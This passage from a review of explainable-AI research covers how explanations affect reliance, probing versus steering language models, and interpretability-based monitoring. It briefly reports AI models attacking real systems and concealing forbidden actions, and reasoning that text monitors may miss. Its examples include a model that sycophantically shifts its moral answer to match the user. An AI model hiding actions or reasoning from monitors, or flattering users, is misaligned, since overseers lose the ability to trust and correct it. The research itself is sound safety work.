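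Meta-analyses broadly agree with these findings. Haag (2024), in *Meta-Analysis*, found that people did better with explained AI advice, but that the explanations weren't the main reason. The effect also varied with the studies' risk of bias. Haag's newer meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), starts from the fact that experiments still disagree, with some showing gains and others showing little effect or even harm.

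Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of comparison. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of human-AI collaboration that updates itself as new studies appear, separately compares people working with AI against people alone and against whichever does better alone, the people or the AI.

### When an explanation makes checking easy

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people accept a model's wrong answers because checking them takes too much effort. If checking an explanation is as hard as doing the task, people have little reason to check it. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

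They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. On the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. Directions in words, such as "left, up, right", described the same path but were much harder to follow, and people who got them relied on the AI as much as people who got no explanation.

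Another version turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, which made errors obvious. Nobody in this group accepted a wrong answer, but it had only 15 people. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, so over-reliance depended partly on how much effort they chose to make.

The result for written directions fits the apartment experiments, in which extra numbers gave people more to read without pointing them to the mistake. But mazes are an unusually favourable case, because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall is correct however the AI found it. A loan officer who learns that the model refused an applicant because of debts and a low income can't check in the same way whether the applicant would have repaid. Even an explanation that is completely faithful to the model may leave the officer unable to tell whether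 the decision is right.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also concludes that the best kind of support depends on the task. It recommends measuring whether people recover from an AI's errors, instead of relying on how confident they feel or how much they say they trust it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), for example, people reported more trust in an AI code reviewer when it gave full explanations than when it gave none. Those ratings don't show whether people trusted the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong.

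### Language models that argue for their answers

A language model usually gives reasons for its answer without being asked. Even if these reasons don't reflect how the model produced the answer, they could help someone who only wants to check whether the answer is true.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes/no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers prepared the answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, and varied whether they included an explanation, links to sources, or both. The table gives the percentage of people who agreed with Theta.

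| Theta's response | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks odd because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one.

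Whether the explanations helped overall depends on how often the model is right. With Theta right half the time, people answered 47.7% of questions correctly with explanations alone and 52.6% with sources alone. If Theta had been right 90% of the time, and people had reacted to its right and wrong answers as they did in the study, they would have scored 72.1% with explanations and 69.2% with sources. Explanations help when the model is nearly always right because they persuade people to agree with it, but this also makes its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

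Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer. For example, Theta answered "yes" to a question about Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, so Brazil has roughly half the continent's people. People still agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The researchers didn't control which questions had contradictions, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

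More persuasive explanations don't seem to help people judge when to trust a model. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that language models' explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making them more accurate on average. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. The persuasive explanations also made people slower.

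### Knowing that an answer is probably wrong

A language model often has better information about its reliability than its explanation conveys. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, with 301 people and three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini). People read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers.

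The researchers measured calibration and discrimination separately. Someone who says "70%" about every answer from a model that is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' normal explanations scored about 0.59.

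Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the model's answer and its stated confidence, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Matching an explanation's wording to the model's internal confidence did help, for example by using "I am not sure" when confidence was low. Steyvers and colleagues randomly varied the wording of the explanations people saw, then analysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately.

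Even so, people's own answers to multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Most people lacked the specialist knowledge the questions required, so when they suspected the model's answer was wrong, they still had to choose among three others. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who rejected the model's answer chose the right one 33% of the time, slightly less often than the model, which had been right on about 39% of those questions.

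## Do the internal signals that reveal a language model's behaviour also change it?

A language model's internal confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones better than people's judgements do. Researchers can also read many other things from a model's internal activity, such as whether a question is about a real place. An engineer who finds such a signal may hope to use it to change the model's behaviour. For example, strengthening the signal that a place doesn't exist might make the model say that it doesn't know the answer.

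Experiments on this question test what an explanation for engineers contains, not how well engineers use it. Most have no human participants. Instead, a program reads or changes the model's internal activity, and a fixed rule or another language model scores the result.

### Reading a model's activity and changing it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers, each of which adds something to them. A final step compares the last list with a stored list for every token in the model's vocabulary. The best matches become the most likely next tokens. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that appears in many of these experiments, has 26 layers and 2,304 activations per token between one layer and the next.

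A direction is another list of 2,304 numbers, which researchers can compare with the activations or add to them. If *h* stands for the activations and *w* for the direction, multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results gives a score, *h*·*w*. A linear probe learns from examples a direction whose score is high when a text has some property and low when it doesn't. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

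$$\text{reading: } \; h \cdot w \qquad\qquad \text{steering: } \; h \to h + \alpha w$$

Researchers can also find a direction without training a probe, by computing the difference in means, which is the average of the activations for texts with the property minus the average for texts without it.

The same direction can be used in both formulas, but it may not work in both. Suppose a layer's activation is (0, 1) for real places and (4, 1) for invented ones, and the model declines to answer exactly when the second number is above 3. The direction (1, 0) separates real from invented places perfectly, but adding any amount of it never makes the model decline. Adding three times the direction (0, 1) always makes the model decline, but that direction doesn't separate the two kinds of place.

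The cosine measures how closely two directions agree:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, as in this example.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simple network trained to rebuild a model's activations by adding a few directions from a very large collection. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used autoencoders with about 131,000 directions, with only about ten active at a time. Researchers call each item in the collection a feature and hope that it stands for something recognisable, such as baseball. Each feature has a reading direction, which determines when it is active, and a writing direction, which it adds to the activations. Researchers usually name a feature based on the texts that activate it, so the name describes the reading direction. To steer with the feature,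 they force it to a high value, which adds more of the writing direction.

### Early doubts

*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, a 2023 paper by Hase, Bansal and two colleagues, gave reason to doubt that finding a signal is enough to control a model. It studied facts such as which city a landmark is in. Other researchers had located such facts by disrupting a model's activations for the landmark's name, then restoring them layer by layer to see which layers brought back the right answer. The results of this tracing gave almost no guidance about which layer's weights to edit to change a fact. Edits to other layers could change it too, although the layer that holds a fact would be expected to be the best place to edit it. Restoring activations is itself an intervention, so even causal evidence about one kind of intervention may not apply to another.

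In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written of single neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. They first observed whether each neuron was active on the texts its description covered and only on those. They then intervened, changing the neuron's activity to see whether this affected the output as the description implied. Even the descriptions that had seemed most reliable made many errors on the first test and had little or no success on the second.

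*Position* makes the same distinction for features. A description may predict when a feature is active on new text without showing that the feature affects anything. It may not even show that the feature is meaningful, since automatic descriptions can score well on random structure.

### Detecting a concept and making a model write about it

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods on both tasks. They used two sizes of Gemma 2 and sampled 500 concepts for each layer they tested, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In the detection test, each method had to distinguish passages that contained a concept from passages that didn't, including some that used a related word in another sense. In the steering test, the model followed ordinary instructions while the method pushed it to bring in the concept. Another language model then gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept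 (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and being fluent (*f*), and the overall score was

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

A fluent reply about the bridge that ignores the instruction therefore scores 0, because one zero makes the whole score zero.

The table gives averages over both models. Detection runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1, and steering from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
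| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting a concept but nearly the worst for steering. The two rows for autoencoder features give the clearest comparison because they differ only in which features were chosen. Choosing features by how well they detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

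A single direction can both detect a concept and make the model write about it. Wu and colleagues trained such directions with ReFT-r1, a method they introduced, which detected concepts about as well as a probe and steered more than five times better. Many directions can detect a concept, and a probe isn't trained to find one that also steers.

Probes don't always steer worse than differences in means. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered replies from three small models, using 150 concepts of their own. On Gemma 2 2B, steering with probes succeeded 23% of the time and steering with differences in means 22%. On Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 11% and 19%. These averages include strengths too low to bring the concept into the reply and strengths so high that they ruined it, so the best setting for each concept would do better. The range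 of strengths that worked varied greatly from concept to concept.

### Features that read and features that write

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give one reason why features often work poorly for steering. They applied the model's output step to each feature to see which tokens it should promote. A feature gets a high input score if it is active when those tokens appear in the text, and a high output score if turning it up makes the model write them. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

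The output score is partly a small steering test, so it isn't surprising that it predicts how well steering works. The more useful result for an engineer is that a feature can look relevant but have little effect on the model's output. The usual method of naming features by the texts that activate them would not reveal this.

Combining many promising features doesn't solve the problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that none of the tested methods kept improving as they added more of their top-ranked features. Replacing the lower half of a top-ranked set with features drawn at random from around the cut-off sometimes improved the results. But if the researchers tried several random sets, some would beat the original by luck.

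Jørgensen and Hansen disagree with the most pessimistic reading of these results. They found that features chosen mainly for detection could also steer a model fairly well. They named features using the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. For instance, they named a feature "baseball" if it was active in posts with that tag and mostly inactive in others. For several of the sites, features named this way steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, although prompting still did better. Requiring a high output score as well improved the results only modestly.

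However, they kept at most the 50 best matches from each run, and only tags that appeared on enough posts. A popular topic like baseball may also be easier to steer towards than the narrow concepts in AxBench, and prompting improved with the new names too. Their results suggest that the features performed badly partly because of poor names, but they don't show that a feature that is good at detecting a concept will usually be good for steering the model towards it.

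### A perfect detector of invented places

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) studies how Gemma 2 2B responds to questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. The model made up an answer to about 70% of 100 such questions. Yet from the fifth layer on, a probe perfectly separated 50 questions of this kind from 50 about real things.

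The researchers then compared two directions for detecting invented things with a direction for declining to answer. To build the declining direction, they averaged the output step's stored lists for tokens such as "No" and "cannot" and subtracted the average for tokens such as "Yes" and "The". They built the first detection direction in the same way, from cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and confident ones such as "Paris". Its cosine with the declining direction was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. The second detection direction was the difference in means between the activations for invented and real things, and its cosine with the declining direction was −0.06. Two unrelated directions with this many entries would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative.

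Galeone and colleagues treat the 0.12 as a small but real link, because the value stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and hardly differed before and after Gemma's training to follow instructions. But their word lists overlap. "I" is on the promoted side of both directions, "The" is on the subtracted side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If the stored lists for different tokens were unrelated and equally long, these three words alone would give a cosine of

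$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{1}{20} - \tfrac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{0.4} \times \sqrt{0.5}} \approx 0.11$$

So the figure may reflect the choice of words more than how the model handles invented places. The directions would still be far from aligned.

The steering results are also more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Adding the difference in means, which was a perfect detector, made the model decline less often, the opposite of what an engineer would want. Raising an autoencoder feature that was active on unfamiliar names to as much as 50 times its value did not change how often the model declined. But adding the detection direction built from cautious openings cut made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%, without making the model decline any of the 50 real questions.

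Galeone and colleagues also tried turning this detection direction 15 degrees towards the declining one. Steering with the turned direction made the model decline 73% of new questions about obviously invented things, up from 40% without steering. For more plausible inventions, such as the "Treaty of Valmora", the rate rose from 13% to 60%. Steering made the model wrongly decline only one of 55 questions about real things. Because these comparisons are with no steering, they don't show that turning the direction helped. In an earlier trial on 20 invented things, the model declined 12 without steering, 17 with the original detection direction and 18 with the turned one.

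### Why the angle doesn't predict control

The same paper describes a behaviour that one direction both detects and controls. When asked for data in a format called JSON, Gemma always wraps the data in the marks that set off a block of code. Galeone and colleagues took the output step's list for JSON's opening bracket and subtracted its list for the code marks to get a direction. Adding this direction in the last six layers removed the marks from every answer while keeping all the answers correct. None of 100 random directions did this. The researchers could also use the direction to tell from the activations whether the model would add the marks.

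Galeone and colleagues tested whether a high cosine shows that a behaviour is steerable, and found that it doesn't. The cosine for formatting is 1 only because they used the same direction to detect the formatting and to remove it. When they built a separate detector from the difference in means, it was nearly at right angles to the direction that removed the formatting marks. Measured this way, the cosine was close to chance for both the behaviour that was easy to steer and the one that wasn't.

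There is also no single detection direction to measure from. The two detectors of invented things both worked almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was only 0.11. The two behaviours did differ in how well the direction that changes each behaviour worked as a detector. The formatting direction detected almost perfectly, while the declining direction scored about 0.7 at telling invented things from real ones. Finding this difference requires testing the directions as well as measuring the angle between them, and two behaviours are too few to establish a general rule.

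### Missed medical emergencies

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether internal signals could correct mistakes with more serious consequences. They gave language models 400 descriptions of patients or messages from patients. Doctors had judged that 144 involved a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and that the rest didn't. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, but a probe of its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with a score of 0.982 out of 1.

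The most effective method subtracted the average activations for the hazards the model had missed from the average for those it had caught. Adding ten times this difference corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards (24%) and disrupted 4 of the 65 correct detections (6%), so the model caught 80 hazards instead of 65. At a tenth of that strength, the method corrected five and disrupted five, while a random direction corrected seven and disrupted seven.

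Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at the highest strength. At half that strength, the model caught ten more hazards overall with their direction and six fewer with a random one, so the improvement probably didn't come just from disturbing the model. But they calculated the direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, which could make it look better than it would on new patients. Their comparison of methods also leaves out the harmless cases, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the steering caused.

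The paper probably overstates the gap between what the model's activations contain and what the model writes. It calculates a gap of 53 percentage points by subtracting the share of hazards the model flagged from a score for how well the probe ranks hazards above harmless cases, but these measure different things. The researchers also decided whether the model had flagged a hazard by searching its reply for certain phrases. This missed replies that recommended contacting the patient's doctor instead of telling the patient to call. A better search raised the model's detection rate from 45% to 73%, so some of the 19 corrections may be changes in wording rather than in medical judgement.

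Other methods did worse. In Steerling-8B, a language model with a built-in layer of named medical concepts, adjusting the concepts most relevant to the hazard corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but disrupted 25 of 47 correct detections. Adjusting random concepts corrected 26 and disrupted 29. Nearly all the concept values were close to zero and seem to have contributed little to the output. The knee X-ray model described earlier, by contrast, calculated its grade from its concepts alone, so correcting a concept had to affect the grade.

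Basu and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. Setting the top 20 features to their values in correctly detected cases changed no outputs, and neither did doubling those values. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change. Their autoencoder may also have been poor, since they trained it only on these 400 cases and it had about 1,455 features active at a time.

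Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried to correct wrong answers to trivia questions by steering seven models along a probe's direction. They tried six steering strengths, and none corrected a single wrong answer in any model. This evidence is limited because the probes' best scores were only 0.58 to 0.73 and the researchers changed just one layer at one position in the text. They also counted only correct answers as successes, but steering can't supply a fact that a model never learned. For questions about such facts, a fairer test would be whether the model admitted that it didn't know.

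### Why a readable signal may have no effect

A signal can be a by-product of whatever causes the output, as in the earlier example of refusals. It can also be in a form that the rest of the model doesn't use. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), probes classified concepts correctly more than 93% of the time at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

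Billa proposes that steering works where a concept is already in a form that the output step can turn into the right word. To test this, Billa applied the output step to the activations at each layer and counted how often the correct next word ranked first. For example, adding a direction for Paris at layer 22 made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". At layer 13, where the output step could not yet produce the right answer, the same method had no effect.

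Across 24 sets of concepts and five models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how far steering could shift the output. Part of that correlation is trivial because many concepts scored about zero on both. Without the concepts near zero, it fell to about 0.5 in two models but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three. Most of the tests used single-token answers, so the measure may be less useful for something like a cautious tone. It tests whether the part of the model that produces words can use the signal, whereas Galeone and colleagues' cosine compares two separately built directions.

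A signal can also be too weak relative to others to change the model's behaviour. When Galeone and colleagues asked about Norlandia, the model gave "Nor", the start of the name, a probability of about 99% as the next token. Removing the detection signal from the activations barely changed this prediction. The rest of the activations were typically about 12 times larger than the part along the detection direction.

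Finally, a model may hold the same information in several parts of its network, so an engineer can read it from any one copy but may have to change all of them to change the output. For example, if a model can identify an invented place from its name, its context and the results of earlier layers, changing one copy may leave enough of the others for the output to stay the same.

### Why a working lever may not describe the model

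Conversely, an activation that changes a model's behaviour when an engineer alters it may not be one the model normally uses to produce that behaviour. In the example with two activations, raising the second number makes the model decline, but that number doesn't indicate whether a place is invented, because it is the same for real and invented places.

Galeone and colleagues' formatting direction shows how this can happen in a real model. The direction reliably removed the code marks, but it was nearly at right angles to the average difference between the model's activations when it added the marks and when it didn't. Using the direction therefore changed the activations in a way that hardly resembled that usual difference.

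A strong enough disturbance can also change a model's outputs regardless of which concept it targets. In Steerling-8B, changing random concepts corrected more missed hazards than changing the relevant ones. If Basu and colleagues had tested only the relevant concepts, they could have mistaken the corrections for evidence that those concepts represented the model's medical judgement. Such a claim needs at least a comparison with random concepts.

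Even an intervention that passes this test supports only a limited conclusion. *Position* argues that if changing some activations makes a model refuse harmful requests, this shows only that the change affects refusals under the conditions tested. Those activations may not be what normally causes the model's refusals, and the change may not work against new attempts to bypass its safeguards. This matters less to an engineer who only needs the model to refuse than to one who wants to predict when it will refuse without the intervention.

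### Better prediction as a means of control

In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have often looked for the wrong signal. Researchers derive most steering directions from texts in which the behaviour has already happened. But a reasoning model may be heading towards a behaviour before the text shows any trace of it, and an engineer who wants to prevent the behaviour needs to know at that point.

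To estimate how likely a behaviour was at each point in a model's reasoning, the researchers stopped the reasoning after each sentence and had the model finish it ten times. If the model complied with a harmful request in seven of the ten endings, they put the probability of compliance at that sentence at 70%. They then trained probes to predict these probabilities from the model's activations. Across four models and six behaviours, the probes were right 64% to 91% of the time about whether the behaviour was more likely than not. Probes trained only on final answers did much worse during the reasoning, although the difference shrank towards the end.

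Kortukov and colleagues used the new probes to control behaviour without altering any activations. At each step, the model wrote several possible next sentences, and a program kept the one with the highest or lowest predicted probability of the behaviour. In one eight-billion-parameter model, this method could lower the rate of choosing short-term rewards from 46% to 5% or raise it to 89%. It could also lower the rate of siding with a user whom other people had judged to be in the wrong from 70% to 14%, or raise it to 94%.

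In this method, an accurate prediction is enough for control, whether or not the signal causes anything, because the program only has to rank sentences that the model has already written. This is like searching a table of a bank's decisions for an approval, except that the probe saves the program from following every option to the end. But the search can only find what the model would write anyway. On some question sets, the model behaved the same way in all ten trial answers to most questions, which leaves less to choose from. Writing several versions of every sentence also takes a lot of computation.

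The method usually damaged the text less than adding a direction did. By a standard measure, it made the text less natural in one of 12 comparisons, while adding a direction did so in nine. But when the researchers used the method to make gpt-oss-20b seek wealth more often, they had to discard 18% of the replies for breaking the required format. Adding a direction also had a stronger effect on some behaviours, especially in the largest model. Because the researchers changed both the signal and the way they used it, these comparisons don't show how much of the benefit came from better prediction.

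Prediction can also reduce the computation needed for ordinary steering. Fan and colleagues trained a program to predict from the activations for the first few tokens whether steering would be too weak, too strong or about right. Its F1 score on new concepts was about 0.7, which was accurate enough to find good steering strengths without generating every reply in full.

### Monitoring a model without fully explaining it

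A signal that can't change a model may still be useful for monitoring it. Basu and colleagues suggest using their probe as a separate monitor that passes likely hazards to a person, instead of trying to make the model correct itself. But the monitor has to be better than simpler alternatives. In the larger models that Roy and colleagues tested, the confidence of the output predicted wrong answers better than their probe did, though they could read the probe before the model had written anything.

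The interpretability team at Anthropic has moved in this direction. For years its main aim was to fully understand how a model works by breaking it into components and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now puts more weight on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team has found a complete account difficult to produce, but has had more success turning internal activity into readable text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

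One reason for the change is that monitoring what a model writes may become less effective. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text could miss more. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

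Besides monitoring models, Anthropic's team still investigates why they have behaved badly, including cases in which they attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. A monitor only has to recognise such behaviour, but to prevent it from happening again, the investigators need to know what caused it.

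## Does optimising an explanation for one purpose make it worse for the other?

An explanation can help with one task and not with another even if the two tasks don't conflict. The cue words in the fake-review experiment, for example, helped people edit reviews without clearly helping or harming their predictions. Suppose *P*(*E*) is how well people predict a model with explanation *E*, and *C*(*E*) is how well they control it. If researchers improve the explanation for prediction, changing it from *E* to *E*′, a conflict means that

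$$P(E') > P(E) \quad \text{and} \quad C(E') < C(E)$$

A comparison of explanations optimised for different purposes has to use the same model, because otherwise a difference in results may come from the model and not the explanation. People also need the same amount of time with each explanation. With unlimited time, a person could read two explanations, one for each purpose, without doing worse at either.

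Most of the apparent evidence of a conflict does not meet this standard. Whether LIME or SHAP did better depended on the task, but nobody had adjusted either method to suit a task. Nor had anyone adjusted the internal features that detect a concept well but steer the model poorly. The apartment experiments come closer, since seeing a simple model's workings made people better at predicting it and sometimes worse at correcting its mistakes, but they compared giving people an explanation with giving them none.

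### Building explanations to order

In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Eura Nofshin and colleagues constructed explanations with chosen properties and tested each on several tasks. They point out that a refused bank applicant may want only the main factors behind a model's decision, while an employee checking whether the model used gender illegally needs to see every factor, however small its effect.

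Their explanations are feature attributions, so each one is a list of weights *w* for the features of an input *x*. They measured three properties, and a lower number is better for each. The first is faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness loss} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[(f(x') - w \cdot x')^2\big]$$

Here *x*′ is an input close to *x*, *f*(*x*′) is the model's output, and *w*·*x*′ is the sum a person would get by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results (one of the weights can serve as a constant). The loss is zero if this sum always equals the model's output. For yes/no outputs, the loss is the share of nearby inputs for which the sum indicates a different answer from the model's.

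Robustness compares the weights *w* for one input with the weights *w*′ for another input within a distance *r*:

$$\text{robustness loss} = \max_{\lVert x - x' \rVert \le r} \frac{\lVert w - w' \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

This is large if two similar applicants get very different explanations. Sparsity is simply the number of weights that aren't zero:

$$\text{sparsity loss} = \sum_d \mathbf{1}[w_d \ne 0]$$

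An explanation with no weights at all would be perfectly sparse and perfectly robust, and also useless. Nofshin and colleagues therefore looked for the most faithful explanation that had the property they wanted:

$$\min_w \ \text{faithfulness loss} \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{property loss} = 0$$

The sparse explanations kept two weights, and the robust ones gave the same weights for every input. A third kind was both sparse and robust, and a fourth, called faithful, had no constraint.

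These properties don't always conflict. If a model only checks whether one number is above a threshold, a single explanation can be the most faithful, the most robust and the sparsest. To create a conflict, the researchers designed a model whose output follows a straight trend with small oscillations on top. With one feature and a trend of 20, it is

$$f(x) = 20x + 5\sin(20x)$$

At *x* = 0.157, the trend has a slope of 20 and the oscillation has a slope of −100, so the slope of the curve is −80. A faithful explanation follows the curve near this point, so its weight is about −80. A robust explanation can't change from point to point, so it follows the trend and its weight is 20. The table compares what each weight predicts if *x* increases with what the model does.

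| Increase in *x* | Faithful explanation | Robust explanation | Actual change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.3 | −24 | +6 | +7.4 |

The faithful explanation is right about the small change but wrong about the large one. So robust explanations should do better in counterfactual simulation with this model only if the questions are about changes large enough to move the input past the oscillation.

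### What happened when people used them

Before recruiting anyone, Nofshin and colleagues ran the tasks on simulated users, which were very simple decision trees trained on ten examples. They tried 18 combinations of task, model and type of user, and chose four for the experiment with people.

The patients were described as aliens and the explanations as advice from an "alien researcher", so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about medicine. For forward simulation, they judged whether an alien was healthy. For counterfactual simulation, they judged whether its risk score would rise or fall after one measurement changed. In a third task, they judged whether a doctor had used a forbidden trait in a diagnosis. Each person was given one task and one kind of explanation. They studied ten examples with the right answers, then answered 30 questions, each with an explanation of the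 case.

Faithful explanations were clearly the best for finding the forbidden trait. The trait often had a small effect on the diagnosis, so sparse explanations could leave it out. One participant stopped trusting the advice after noticing that it gave the trait a weight of zero even in examples where the doctor had used the trait.

The researchers also conclude that faithful explanations are best for forward simulation and robust ones for counterfactual simulation. This reversal is what we would expect if the two purposes conflicted, but the evidence for it is weak. Of 287 people recruited, 156 passed the comprehension checks, leaving a median of 10 per combination of task and explanation. Of the 17 differences between explanations predicted from simulated users, only 7 appeared among all participants. The difference between faithful and robust explanations wasn't significant in either simulation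 task.

Thirteen of the 17 differences appeared among the better-scoring half of each group, including both differences between faithful and robust explanations. There was reason to look at this half because, in at least one condition, scores clustered around 30 out of 30 and around 15, the score expected from guessing. Some people had apparently worked out how to use the explanations and others hadn't. But choosing people by their scores leaves about five per group and makes each group look more uniform than it was, so differences due to chance can look significant. Choosing them with a separate test would have been safer.

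The experiment's design also favoured the explanations predicted to do best. Nofshin and colleagues picked models that they knew would make the properties conflict, and they picked some of the test questions because simulated users had answered them correctly with the predicted best explanation and wrongly with the others. This was reasonable for testing whether simulated users can anticipate what real users will do, but the results can't be used to estimate how often such conflicts arise with ordinary models.

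More importantly, each task used a different model, so no human participant used explanations of the same model for both kinds of simulation. The model in the forward simulation task relied on one of two features, depending on the value of a third, and had no oscillations. Simulated users also tried forward simulation on the model with oscillations, but the explanations made little difference, and the researchers left that combination out of the human experiment.

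The forward simulation task may also have measured arithmetic more than understanding. By definition, a person can calculate the output from a faithful explanation, and participants had the explanation for the case they were judging. Hase and Bansal would count this as a leak. The effect of time pressure fits this reading. The researchers expected sparse explanations to do best under time pressure because they require fewer multiplications. Sparse explanations beat faithful ones under time pressure among the better-performing half of participants, but none of the predicted differences was significant across all participants.

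Finally, the participants were doing counterfactual simulation rather than control, because they never had to choose which measurement to change or by how much. Some people with robust explanations did well by ignoring them and learning rules from the ten examples, such as that a higher pulse lowers the risk. The researchers suggest that an explanation that never changes is easy to ignore, so the content of the robust explanations may not account for all of their advantage.

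More faithfulness doesn't always bring better predictions either. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gave people feature attributions that were correct to different degrees, in a task where prior knowledge didn't help. A moderate loss of correctness made their predictions worse, but further losses changed little. Even with fully correct explanations, only some people predicted well. A designer who gives up some faithfulness to gain another property may therefore make people's predictions worse at first, but giving up more may make little further difference.

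### Training a model to write predictable reasons

A language model's explanations are easier to optimise because developers can train the model to write reasons that score well on a prediction test. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) did this with the reasoning that models write before they answer.

Hase and Potts added a hint to each of a set of two-choice questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. The model wrote out its reasoning and gave an answer. A second language model, the simulator, read the question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicted what the model would have answered without the hint. If the prediction was wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrote the reasoning to state the hint's influence, with up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction. They then trained the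 model towards reasoning that had led to correct predictions and away from reasoning that had led to wrong ones. They gave extra weight to cases in which the reasoning changed whether the simulator's prediction was correct, and repeated the process for up to six rounds.

In one example, a woman asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat her husband's last donut, and the question ends with the user's opinion that the answer is no. Before training, the model answered no and didn't mention that opinion as a reason. After training, it still answered no, but first wrote that it would normally answer yes and added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

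To score the results, the researchers combined the share of influenced answers that the simulator detected with its rate of false alarms:

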